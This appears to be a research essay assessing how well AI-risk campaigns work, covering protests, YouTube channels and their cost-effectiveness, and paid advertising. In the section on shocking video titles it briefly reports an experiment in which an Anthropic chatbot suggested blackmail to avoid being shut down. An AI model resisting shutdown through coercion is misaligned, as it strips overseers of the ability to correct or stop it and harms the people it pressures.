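5. They repeat the analysis with rain on days when nobody protested. These are placebo tests. Rain on an ordinary day should not predict votes, and if it does, something other than the protest is producing the result.

Madestam and colleagues (2013) applied the method to the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Where it rained, Republicans later won fewer votes, a difference equal to 1.04% of the population, or 1,040 votes in a county of 100,000 people. The estimate of 12.59 votes per protester implies that rain kept about 83 people in such a county at home.

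The Tea Party study holds up well. Rain on the day of the rallies did not predict how counties had voted in 2008, before the movement existed. Almost none of the 627 placebo dates produced an effect as large as the real one. Democrats did not gain votes where Republicans lost them, which suggests that the rallies got sympathetic people to vote and converted few opponents.

The other studies are less consistent. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) found that people from places where the weather was good on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, were more supportive of environmental spending years later. The gain was 0.9 points overall, too small to rule out chance, but 1.67 points among people who had been under 20 at the time. Rates of birth defects, which pollution can cause, were also lower in those places a decade later. Rain on other days predicted neither result. Larreboure and González (2021)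 found that the Women's March of 2017 brought female candidates about three votes per protester. But rain did not predict turnout at that march, so the study had to use a more complicated mix of weather measures, which makes mistakes harder to spot.

Klein Teeselink and Melios (2021) used rainfall to estimate the effect of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests and reported that the protests raised the Democratic vote. But the study failed its placebo tests, because rain also appeared to affect the vote in six of nine periods when it should have had no effect, including a fortnight about a month before the protests began. They suggest that the earlier rain may only appear to matter because a wet June often follows a wet spring. That may be right, but the study can't establish it.

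Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, pooled the Tea Party and Women's March results and left out Black Lives Matter because of the failed tests. He estimated that when an extra 1% of the population protests, the side they favour gains about 12 percentage points of the vote. The standard error is 4 points, so the plausible range is about 4 to 20. When he assumed that each published study had an unpublished counterpart that found no effect, the estimate fell by almost half, to 6.4 points, and was no longer clearly different from zero. Dickens is 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts, but much less sure how far the finding extends. He gave money to PauseAI US in 2024 and says he would prefer to find that protests work, though it is some reassurance that the study he excluded was favourable to protests.

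### What 300 marchers might be worth

If the Tea Party figure of 12.59 votes per protester held for AI protests, the February march of about 300 people in London would have yielded about 3,800 votes. That is about six votes in each of Britain's 650 parliamentary constituencies.

Even the figure of six is probably unreliable. The estimate of 12.59 comes from one study, and the Women's March estimate is a quarter as large. Both movements put hundreds of thousands of people or more on the streets, in many towns at once. The researchers measured how results varied among those towns, so we can't use their findings to predict the effect of a single march of 300 people in a capital city. If most of a march's influence comes from news coverage, that influence won't grow in proportion to the crowd. A march too small to be reported may achieve nothing, while one that barely makes the evening news may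 achieve far more per person than the average.

The political setting was also different. A conservative encouraged by a Tea Party rally could vote Republican at the next election, but no major party promised a pause to a Londoner who wanted one after hearing about the February march. The Tea Party rallies seem to have worked by getting existing supporters to the polls, so a movement without a candidate can't count on the same effect. It would have to persuade people or put pressure on politicians directly, and the rainfall studies provide less evidence on whether protests can do either.

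The studies suggest that large peaceful protests in the United States have usually helped their causes, so it would be odd to assume that peaceful protests about AI do harm. The evidence doesn't justify putting a number on how much they help.

### When tactics put people off

Violence is the clearest case of backfire. Wasow (2020) used rainfall to study violent protests in the United States in the 1960s and found that they cut the Democratic share of the white vote by about 5.6 percentage points. AI safety campaigners have good reason to fear the same reaction. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned in Fortune (2026) that people easily confuse violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause.

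Peaceful disruption is harder to judge. Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, broke away from PauseAI partly because PauseAI doesn't allow civil disobedience. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, calls such direct action "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to turn the public against the whole movement and give AI companies an excuse to treat campaigners as criminals.

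Experiments by Feinberg and colleagues (2020) support Fournes. According to a summary by Social Change Lab, extreme tactics by animal rights, anti-Trump and anti-abortion activists reduced support for the causes themselves. Research on climate protest is more encouraging. A 2025 review of 50 studies by Thomas-Walters and colleagues at Yale found strong evidence that climate activism affects public opinion and news coverage, but little that it leads directly to new policy. Several of the studies in Social Change Lab's summary found that disruption helped. For instance, Extinction Rebellion's 2019 blockades strengthened environmental attitudes in Britain, and concern about climate change in Germany rose by about 1.2 percentage points after similar protests.

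In April 2023 the group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, the biggest event in British racing, in a protest that reached many people but also backfired. Rogers, Özden and colleagues counted more than 400 articles mentioning the group in a single day, and its spokespeople received over 60 interview invitations. Donations and sign-ups rose sharply. People who had heard more about the protest reported thinking more about animal welfare, but they became less likely to agree that society should change how it treats animals used for entertainment or food.

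Rogers and colleagues did not choose at random who heard about the protest, so other differences between people may explain part of the result. Attitudes worsened among people who already had little sympathy for animal rights and improved among the much smaller group who had a lot. Social Change Lab later found that the damage seemed to fade and that attitudes had improved after six months.

A randomised trial gives a better idea of how ordinary news coverage of protests affects readers. For *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt's team collected every mainstream British news article about disruptive environmental protest over two years and drew 100 at random, favouring the more widely read. They showed each article to about 26 people and compared the 2,573 readers with 649 people who had read nothing.

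| Outcome | Without an article | Change among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top national problem | 13% | +13% |
| Supported three environmental policies, on average | 47% | +3% |
| Saw themselves as environmentalists | 54% | −5% |
| Concern about climate change | Not given | No measurable effect |
| Intention to act | Not given | No measurable effect |

Vandeweerdt does not specify whether the changes are percentage points or proportions of the starting figure, and for the first row the difference is large. Either way, after reading one article, people were slightly more likely to support the protesters' goals and slightly less likely to see themselves as one of them. The effects may add up as people read more articles, or they may vanish within days.

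Dislike of protesters is therefore different from loss of support for their cause. A poll in which most people condemn a road blockade doesn't show that the blockade backfired. After the Grand National protest, support for the cause itself fell, at least for a while. In the trial, people identified less with environmentalists but supported their policies more. Vandeweerdt's team asked twelve colleagues whether identity or policy support mattered more. Six leaned towards policy support, one towards identity, and five thought it too uncertain to call. Disruption may serve AI campaigns less well. Climate groups already have large memberships, but AI groups are still trying to recruit people, and someone who thinks "I'm not like them" is unlikely to join.

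Disruption can also help a movement's moderates, presumably because they look reasonable compared with the radicals. This is one form of the radical flank effect, in which a movement's extreme wing changes support for its moderate wing. After climate activists blocked the M25, the motorway around London, Social Change Lab found that people who knew about the protests had become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older, more moderate group. Simpson and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in experiments.

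If the same thing happened with AI, people annoyed by Stop AI or Pull the Plug might warm to PauseAI, and Fournes would have less to fear. But most people in Britain had heard of Friends of the Earth before anyone blocked the M25, and PauseAI is much less familiar. Someone who first hears about AI risk when protesters block a doorway may not know that a moderate group exists, and may judge the whole cause by those protesters. No published study has tested this for AI.

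Hunger strikes avoid some of these problems because they inconvenience hardly anyone except the striker, but they still depend on the press. Elliot Callender, who began one outside Anthropic in November 2026, said it "would be bad press for Anthropic" if he had to continue for 40 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. By 2 December he was on day ten. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a movement that talks about apocalypse but is mostly reluctant to take drastic measures. Observers may see that restraint as good sense, or as a sign that campaigners don't fully believe their own warnings.

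### Do small protests grow, or mark the cause as fringe?

Some people who share PauseAI's fears think its early protests were a mistake. They worry that many people will first hear of AI existential risk from a handful of protesters with placards, and that the impression will last. A slogan on a placard can't explain the argument behind it, so passers-by can't tell a careful group with expert support from a group of cranks. People may also associate any unfamiliar protest with disorder, which AI companies could exploit. On this view, campaigners should explain the danger through other channels first and protest once the public understands it.

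Organisers reply that small protests are the only way to get large ones. Each protest teaches volunteers how to get permission from the police, talk to reporters and bring people back. When something alarming happens, a movement with that experience can respond within days. They point to Germany, where a strong environmental movement was ready to mobilise after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, while countries without one saw little protest. They also say the public is friendlier than their critics think. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, handed out leaflets outside Brixton tube station in London in autumn 2026 and found that someone stopped to talk every few minutes.

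Large protests don't always need a long series of small ones first. The 2012 protests against American copyright bills grew without one, and so did the protests against a new railway station in Stuttgart. But the Stuttgart protesters could draw on decades of environmental campaigning in southern Germany. Large protests may not need earlier small protests on the same subject, but they seem to need people who know how to organise. Critics also suspect that a movement which stays small for many months is unlikely to start growing. PauseAI's San Francisco protests looked like evidence for this, since they stayed at about 25 to 40 people for some time.

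Recent turnout in London supports the organisers' case. PauseAI UK's early protests drew about 20 people. Miller says attendance doubled roughly every seven months, although the early figures were flat and Pull the Plug supplied perhaps half of the February crowd. At that rate, 300 marchers in February would have become about 700 by late November. If 1,000 came, turnout exceeded the trend, and PauseAI organised the march without an equal partner. The growth came after the Hugging Face hack and the Anthropic resignation, so critics can fairly say public awareness had to come first. But without three years of small protests, PauseAI might not have been able to turn that awareness into a march.

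Neither side has good evidence about first impressions. The rainfall studies don't provide any, because they all cover large protests whose aims were already familiar. A version of Vandeweerdt's trial could settle much of the argument quite cheaply. Researchers would show real news reports about small AI protests to randomly chosen people who know little about the subject, then ask them a few weeks later whether they take the risk seriously and would support limits on AI. If the critics are right, these people should score lower than people who weren't shown the reports.

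### The case of genetically modified crops

In the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, small protests accompanied a large change in policy. In the mid-1980s most Europeans had not heard of the technology, and until 1990 governments barely regulated it. Powerful companies expected large profits, and no disaster had shown the crops to be dangerous, but the activists still won. From 1999 the European Union stopped approving new GM crops for several years. By 2018 European farmers grew them on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

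The protests against GM crops were often tiny and sometimes absurd. One group dressed as superheroes and occupied offices of the seed company Monsanto, and another stripped naked at the World Food Summit. Both got plenty of press attention. There seem to have been no marches of tens of thousands in those years, yet public opposition rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. This suggests that small, odd protests don't always mark a cause as fringe.

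That doesn't prove the protests caused the change. Mad cow disease became a scandal in 1996, the year the first GM crops arrived in Europe, and scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997. Neither event had anything to do with the safety of GM food, but together they made people distrust the food industry and genetic science. Newspapers became more hostile too. The protests may have directed existing alarm at GM food, and similar stunts in a calmer decade might have failed.

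AI campaigners now have some of the same advantages. Polls show widespread worry, and the Hugging Face hack was an alarming event that, unlike the cloning of Dolly, bears directly on their argument. Their opponents may not be able to defeat them with money alone. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998 and still lost, although technology investors have set up far larger political funds for AI.

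AI protesters lack two advantages that the GM campaign had. First, Green parties sat in several European governments and could act on what protesters wanted. PauseAI UK has found some sympathetic politicians, and more than 60 signed its 2025 letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, but signing a letter takes far less power than a minister has. Second, GM campaigners could win one country or company at a time. Individual governments banned particular crops, and between March 1998 and spring 1999 every major supermarket took GM ingredients out of its products. Shoppers lost almost nothing, because GM food had offered them little.

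Nobody in the AI industry is as easy to pressure as those supermarkets were. The companies building the most advanced models answer to investors who expect enormous returns, many of their customers like the products, and governments fear falling behind China. The closest equivalents are the local officials who decide on data centres, because protesters can win them over one at a time.

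## How far do online videos and social media reach, and how do they fail?

Online video can reach far more people than attend a march, and several videos about AI risk have passed a million views. Campaigners reach these viewers by funding channels that specialise in AI risk, sponsoring creators who already have an audience, or training new creators. But a view may come from someone who stopped watching after half a minute.

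### Specialists, sponsors and training schemes

Robert Miles has explained AI risk on YouTube for about ten years, on his own channel and as a guest on the computer science channel Computerphile. Rational Animations makes animated films about it. Drew Spartz runs Species, which has more than 300,000 subscribers. 80,000 Hours runs AI in Context, whose first big video retold *AI 2027*, a scenario in which humans lose control of AI within a few years.

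These channels' budgets differ widely, according to figures Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen collected for *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025). Rational Animations had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels in the study combined. Spartz had made all the Species videos for about $200,000 in total, counting a year of his own time. The *AI 2027* video cost 80,000 Hours about $126,000, more than half of it for staff time.

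ControlAI paid to reach other channels' audiences because its own channel had only about 8,000 views. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views and a SciShow episode it sponsored got 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the forum version of Abramovitch and Chen's article, Spartz roughly estimated that sponsors usually pay $30,000 to $70,000 for a video with a million views, or 14 to 33 views per dollar. The specialist channels Species and AI in Context each got about 35 views per dollar. Sponsorship is therefore not obviously cheaper than a good specialist channel, but it reaches people who subscribed for reasons other than AI.

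Training schemes back creators in the hope that they will build an audience later. The Frame Fellowship, which Chen co-founded, took 11 creators from more than 150 applicants and supported them in San Francisco for eight weeks in early 2026. The other founder's account, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, reports that they made over 260 pieces with an estimated seven million views in total. That is about 27,000 views per piece, and up to 40% of the fellows' output could be on other subjects. Six in ten fellows later won grants or contracts, so funders evidently liked the work, but those funders were groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, which already cared about AI risk.

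"Plz Don't Kill Us" was a looser experiment. In July 2026 nearly 60 creators lived rent-free at a conference centre in Berkeley, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid part of the cost. Each had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, on almost any subject, or leave. Most of them never went viral, according to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, and the most watched video was a sketch about a woman who texts her ex-boyfriend. The organisers mainly wanted to win over creators who would later bring their own followers. They had at least one success with Avalon Warren, who usually posts about hair and fashion to 1.3 million followers but made a video about the Hugging Face hack.

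The Future of Life Institute's media accelerator pays for projects directly. According to its application form, it has a budget of $100,000 a month, enough for roughly ten videos a year at AI in Context's cost per video.

### Team Human's 300 million subscribers

On 3 October 2026, more than 60 creators launched Team Human, a campaign for international agreements to slow AI down. Spartz founded it with Mario Joos and Oliver Gilpin, and the Center for AI Safety supports it. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* lists Mark Rober, who has 83 million YouTube subscribers, and the animated science channel Kurzgesagt, which has 26 million. Together, the creators have more than 300 million subscribers.

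But this total is not the number of people reached. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites a la IA avanzada* (2026) points out that it counts neither unique people nor signatures. Someone who follows five of the channels is counted five times. Subscribers also miss many of the videos a channel posts. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that many of the creators made a video about the campaign, but others may only have let the campaign use their names. Five channels supply about half of the total, so the campaign's reach depends heavily on what those five post.

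Signatures would be a better measure. When the Center for AI Safety announced the campaign, it gave the subscriber total but no signature count. A separate petition for human control of AI, Ekō's *The Human Statement*, had 340,000 signatures in September 2026. If Team Human collected as many, it would have one signature for roughly every 900 subscriptions.

The creators also signed for different reasons. Joseph's Machines, a channel with nearly eight million subscribers, cited the Hugging Face hack. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos was worried about misinformation. Team Human responds to all of these worries with one demand, a slowdown, but a follower who signs because of misinformation may lose interest once platforms start labeling fake videos.

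### What a dollar of video buys

Abramovitch and Chen wanted a unit that would let donors compare channels, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does for health charities. Chen works at Manifund, a funding platform that has backed AI safety videos, so he had an interest in the answer as well as access to the people who knew the costs. They chose the viewer-minute, one minute of a video watched by one person, and adjusted it for quality:

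Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

They then divided by cost, counting a market wage for creators who worked unpaid and subtracting any income from advertising and sponsors. Abramovitch used creators' own viewing data where they sent it, and otherwise generally assumed that people watched a third of each video.

The last three terms in the formula are judgements. The audience weight is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for someone with more influence, money or relevant talent. Fidelity measures how well a minute of video gets its message across, relative to a minute of an average Robert Miles video, which is set at 1. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches the one the evaluator most wants to send.

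*Writing Doom*, a 2024 short film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, illustrates the calculation. The film is 27 minutes long and had 507,000 views when a commenter did the calculation. If the average viewer watched a third of it, total viewing time was about 4.56 million minutes (507,000 × 27 × ⅓). The film won a $20,000 prize in a Future of Life Institute contest. If the film's cost equaled the prize, each dollar bought about 228 viewer-minutes before any quality weights.

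The answer changes a great deal when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | 228 |
| The film cost $10,000 | 456 |
| People watched 12% of it | 82 |
| The cost includes six months of Shepherd's time, at $100,000 a year | 65 |

All of the changes are plausible. Michaël Trazzi, the hunger striker who now leads Stop the AI Race, also makes videos about AI. He thinks the film may have cost less than $10,000, and says viewers watch only 12% of his most popular podcasts. The six months are a guess, but Abramovitch and Chen's method requires counting some cost for Shepherd's time.

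Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good channels get 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. They put the figure at about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar for promoting videos on YouTube, and 10 for paying people the world's average wage to watch. Part of the gap comes from the quality weights, which are well above 1 for some channels and are not applied to these two benchmarks. However, the benchmarks leave out the cost of making a video, which would widen the gap.

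The organisers of the Plz Don't Kill Us bootcamp hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would have bought. Transformer doesn't report the budget, but the video essayist CJ the X, a mentor there, called it a "multi-million-dollar thing". At the three cents per view that Abramovitch and Chen use for YouTube promotion, $2 million would buy about 67 million views. The bootcamp's hit video about AI got just over six million. The bootcamp probably did not beat advertising in its first month, but it could still prove worthwhile if a few of the creators it trained become famous.

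### How far the ranking depends on judgement

Species and the interview podcast Cognitive Revolution came near the top of Abramovitch and Chen's ranking, as did other well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips generally did worse. Rational Animations came eighth because it spent a lot.

Some of these rankings depend on how costs are counted. Cognitive Revolution cost an estimated $750,000 over two years but earned about $500,000, so Abramovitch and Chen counted only the net cost of $250,000, which tripled its score. A donor deciding whether to fund a channel may well want to subtract its income, but someone asking which format uses people's time best may not.

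Other estimates depended on data that the creators disputed. Miles was originally credited with 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million, or 32 per dollar. He replied that the total was nearer 144 million including his Computerphile videos, and that he had received only about $300,000 in grants. Those corrections would give 479 viewer-minutes per dollar. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to cover ten years of Miles's time. At that cost, the corrected total gives 144 per dollar. Trazzi noticed that the Future of Life Institute's podcast had been credited with all 17 million views on the institute's channel, although the podcast itself had about one million.

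Michael Dickens, who pooled the studies of protest, recalculated the ranking without quality weights. He first counted views per dollar. He then combined views and viewer-minutes by dividing each by the average across channels, multiplying the two results and taking the square root.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
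| Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's podcast) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

The order barely changes except for the TikTok clips, which fall from first to fifth. This is partly because Dickens used the original figure for their viewing time, 18 minutes per dollar. Based on Trazzi's own data, the figure is about 160 minutes per dollar, even after Abramovitch raised the cost to include unpaid weeks. With the corrected figure, the clips come first in both columns.

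The case against short clips rests almost entirely on the quality weights. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's clips a combined weight of 0.1, which reduces 160 viewer-minutes per dollar to 16, not much better than paid promotion. Trazzi thought the weight should be 1.0, which would keep the figure at 160, level with the good channels. He was judging his own work, and had first proposed 2.0 before another commenter persuaded him that he had overestimated how much a TikTok viewer takes in. But Abramovitch had no measurements to support his 0.1 either. This tenfold disagreement is enough to decide whether a funder should pay for clips at all.

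The audience weights are also poorly suited to measuring public outreach. Abramovitch gave Miles's viewers a weight of 12 and those of Rational Animations a 4, partly because he had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers and all of them thought of Miles first. Nearly all of these people were at a San Francisco venue or a weekly social event, and a few said Miles's videos had led them to work in the field. Asking them is a sensible way to find channels that recruit researchers. But in a campaign to move public opinion, a truck driver's vote counts as much as a computer science student's, so most of the threefold difference should disappear.

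The study also covers only channels that survived, so its averages overstate what a funder should expect from a new one. Even a proven channel may not repeat its best result. AI in Context's score came from one video, and a team member warned that the next would probably do less well. The host of Doom Debates objected that the method undervalues young shows that may grow. Abramovitch declined to count future growth because every creator would predict high growth.

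Abramovitch and Chen accept much of this. They published the spreadsheet so that people could enter their own weights, and Abramovitch wrote that the results shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. Chen said it was better to have "some made-up numbers" than none. That is reasonable if people use the result to find out where they disagree. The cost and viewing data are useful to anyone, but a donor who follows the final ranking also adopts Abramovitch's opinions about which audiences matter and what they should hear.

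### Watching, learning and acting

Several critics said that Abramovitch and Chen had measured the wrong thing. One said that counting viewer-minutes is like judging a charity by the number of bed nets it hands out rather than the number of malaria cases it prevents. Another, who makes interactive training videos, pointed out that YouTube exists to sell advertising and provides no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their minds. Before and after his own workshops, he asks people how important AI is. The share who compare it to the evolution of humans typically rises from about 10% to 40%, although people who attend a workshop on AI have already shown some interest.

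Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first, in which case the method overrates long videos by counting every minute equally. Abramovitch replied that nobody takes action because of a video lasting a minute or less, and that the value of extra minutes falls only slightly. He said he might prefer 100 million people watching a two-minute video to four million watching an hour-long one, but would choose the hour-long video if five or six million watched it. The long video would therefore need between 240 and 360 million minutes of viewing to match 200 million minutes of the short one. Even by his own judgement, a minute of the long video is worth only about 55% to 85% as much as a minute of the short one.

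Spartz suggested looking at what advertisers pay, since they care whether an audience acts. He said that a view of a short clip earns 10 to 100 times less than a view of a longer video, and that creators who make only clips struggle to get their followers to buy a product or join a protest. But advertisers don't pay in proportion to length. Spartz's 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and his 10-minute one about $4, a difference he attributed to the number of advertisements YouTube can fit in.

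About 1.4 million people saw Trazzi's most viewed TikTok clip, 217,000 watched it to the end, and 11,000 began to follow him. Although that is less than 1% of viewers, it is still a lot of people for one clip, and they will see his later videos without anyone paying to reach them again.

Surveys can measure belief directly. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that places articles about AI risk in mainstream media, surveys people before and after they see its material. According to its founder, an average of 22% come to see AI as an existential risk and still do later. He multiplied that rate by estimated readership to claim 1.8 million converts. That total is probably far too high, because many newspaper readers skip the articles that survey participants are given to read, and the founder admits that the readership figures may be inflated. But the before-and-after survey is a good idea,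 and the group has also used it on a few YouTube videos.

Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* proposes measuring impact by multiplying a video's views by the share that lead to an action the video asked for. Its example is "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", released in May 2025 by Siliconversations, a small animation channel. The whole video urged people to email their representatives with a tool made by ControlAI. About 80,000 views produced more than 2,000 emails, or about 25,000 per million views, while ControlAI's campaigns as a whole have produced about 1,000 messages per million impressions. This is a very good result, although the two rates aren't directly comparable because an impression is much less than a view. One person can also send several emails, so the 2.5% ratio of emails to views is not the share of viewers who acted.

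Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI. It got 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails than the Siliconversations video, according to people Trazzi spoke to at both organisations. He thinks the request made the difference, since Siliconversations talked about little else. The audiences may have differed too. A small channel's regular viewers are probably more committed than the million or so strangers who come across a popular animation, though some of those strangers may act years later. Even so, a video without a clear request misses the chance to direct the few viewers who are ready to act straight away.

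ControlAI could find out how much the request matters by giving every sponsored video its own link and publishing the number of emails from each. It could also ask one creator to release two versions of the same video, one that ends with a request and one built around it.

### Who sees the videos

YouTube and TikTok base their recommendations partly on what people have already watched. Someone who finishes one video about AI risk will probably see another, while someone who skips it may never see the subject again. Trazzi has found that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all of the channels that make them. If five channels each get a million views for a video about *AI 2027*, the total audience may be much closer to one million people than five million.

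Repetition can help. Trazzi says he needed several versions of *AI 2027* to absorb it. One commenter argued that short clips are valuable mainly because they lead the platform to show newcomers more of the same. The tenth video is useful to a newcomer and almost useless to someone who has believed the argument for years, though both viewers add equally to the view count.

Creators can distinguish regular viewers from new ones to some extent, because YouTube reports how many views come from subscribers. Dickens suggested that if a channel usually gets 10,000 views and one video gets 100,000, outsiders could treat the extra 90,000 as new people.

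Sponsors can also choose creators whose followers would not otherwise come across the subject. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow, has an audience that is about 70% female and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora. She talks about AI mainly in connection with work. Someone watching her channel is more likely to be hearing about AI risk for the first time than someone watching Species.

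### Titles that drift towards shock

Spartz made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", citing a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views.

The new title was based on a real experiment and brought it to a very large audience. But it also shows how creators get pulled towards the most alarming version of a story without deciding to exaggerate. If they try several titles and keep the one that gets the most clicks, their titles will become more frightening over time. Spartz has since moved from industry news towards stories about how AI could take over, which he says appeal to "the most primal caveman emotion".

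Short clips can lose all their context. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* describes a popular clip in which a humanoid robot "shoots" a man with a fake gun during a role-play. Commenters took it as a warning about unpredictable AI, and some expressed hopelessness. Someone who later learns that the scene was staged has a reason to doubt the next video, even if it covers a real incident such as the Hugging Face hack. View counts don't measure that loss of trust, because the person's view has already been counted.

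### Creators who have their own views

A sponsor can't control what a video's creator believes. Hank Green, who doubts that AI will kill us, said he ran the episode ControlAI sponsored because he wants his viewers to hear a range of views. He has also interviewed critics of the AI companies' hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His independence probably makes the episode more credible, but viewers who ask his opinion will hear that the sponsor is likely wrong.

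Sponsors also become associated with a creator's reputation. In August 2026, Green made headlines for his own use of AI. *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) reports that many creators and their partners began to reconsider how they use AI.

The most-viewed AI video from the Plz Don't Kill Us bootcamp, by Avisha NessAiver, debunked misinformation about how much water data centres use and got more than six million views. Correcting false claims is worth doing, but the video's most likely political effect was to make people less worried about data centres, and environmental harm was the most effective argument in Social Change Lab's trial. Anyone who judged the bootcamp by views would still count this video as its greatest success.

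Viewers may also distrust whoever is paying. When applications for the bootcamp opened, the technology investor Marc Andreessen called the scene around it a "lifestyle grift" that ran on "unaccountable dark money". Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you'd defile a cow* called the bootcamp a content farm and took its headline from the obscene final question on the application form. The organisers had kept the question to put off people who would not fit in, but it gave reporters something to write about other than AI.

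One fellow agreed that the scheme technically fits the definition of a manufactured movement made to look spontaneous. The organisers tried not to dictate opinions. They told fellows that they didn't have to mention AI and said they would welcome videos arguing that AI isn't dangerous. But Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and saw none that argued this. People who live for a month with hosts they admire may come to agree with them without being told to.

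Clear labels partly address this. According to Diario TI, Team Human says no creator took money for signing, and any videos the Center for AI Safety sponsors separately must be labelled as sponsored. But disclosure can't remove the suspicion that campaigners and AI companies belong to the same small community. CJ the X said the people running the bootcamp use AI more than anyone else CJ knows. An opera singer who took part said her friends feel an "automatic ick" when AI comes up, and that she felt it herself at the July march in San Francisco. Viewers like her friends may care more about who is speaking than about anything in the script, which is a reason to fund creators they already trust.

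## Can paid advertising shift opinion on AI risk?

An online video depends on a platform's recommendations to find its audience, but an advertiser can pay to choose who sees a message, how often and when. The advertiser can also leave some places out and compare them with the rest. Election candidates seldom do this because, according to The New Republic, none of them will willingly stop advertising to find out whether it works. A group that campaigns on AI risk doesn't face an election, so it could run such a test fairly easily, but no group appears to have published one.

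The best evidence comes from election advertising, where randomised studies find small effects that fade quickly. Advertisements about AI may do better because fewer people have made up their minds about it. But campaigners have spent much of their money on advertisements that don't mention extinction, or even AI.

### What the advertisements asked for

The Future of Life Institute launched its "Protect What's Human" campaign in February 2026. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that the campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *Protect what's human* (Combs) describes two of the campaign's 60-second advertisements. The first is about whether children will still have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and tells viewers that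 machines can't raise children. The second praises the hands that built America and ends with "regulate AI". The lines that Hardin and Combs quote don't mention extinction.

The institute reported that large majorities in all five states already supported regulating AI, so the advertisements had few people left to convert. They could still have made the issue matter more to viewers, or shown politicians that someone would spend money on it. The second aim seems to have been important, since the institute spent $1.2 million in North Carolina on television, streaming and online advertisements to convince state lawmakers that time was running out, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026). The institute doesn't appear to have published a measure of either effect.

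The Alliance for Secure AI, a new group, took a blunter approach in June 2025. It spent a six-figure sum on advertisements around Washington, with different versions for different political audiences. One used a podcast clip of Senator Ted Cruz asking Elon Musk about the odds of killer robots annihilating humanity (QOSHE, *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance*, 2025).

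The Replacement.AI billboards, which went up in New York and San Francisco that autumn, advertised a company that doesn't exist. SFist (2025) photographed one that thanked artists for donating their life's work to the company's AI, "uncompensated lmao", and another that said the AI reads your daughter bedtime stories, romances her and deepfakes her. The company's website offers a chatbot for children called HUMBERT but also asks visitors to contact their representatives and push for stricter rules, according to The Decoder's *A parody website mocks the hype and dangers*. Passers-by therefore had to visit the site to learn the campaign's purpose.

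Some people took the satirical billboards seriously. Gazetteer SF quotes a Reddit user who complained that "nobody recognizes this is satire". That is an exaggeration, but San Francisco is full of serious AI billboards, and Landymore's *Bystanders Horrified by Slightly-Too-Honest AI Billboard* describes many of those as dystopian too. The satirical billboards did get press coverage well beyond the streets where they stood, which is probably the main reason to buy a few strange ones.

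Anthropic's "hard questions" film of July 2026 asked the least of its viewers. It presents the hopes and worries of people the company had spoken to. In the accompanying announcement, *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the company asks the public to send in more questions and promises to report what it does about them. One example question is whether AI makes the world more dangerous. Viewers learn that people worry about AI, but the announcement doesn't ask them to support any law or limit.

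### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

AI became a common subject of American election advertising in 2026, though most of the advertisements were not about extinction. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements about holding technology companies to account, and cites estimates that campaigns spent $60 million on them. It found only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. Most of the 2026 advertisements blamed technology companies for high living costs or corruption in Washington.

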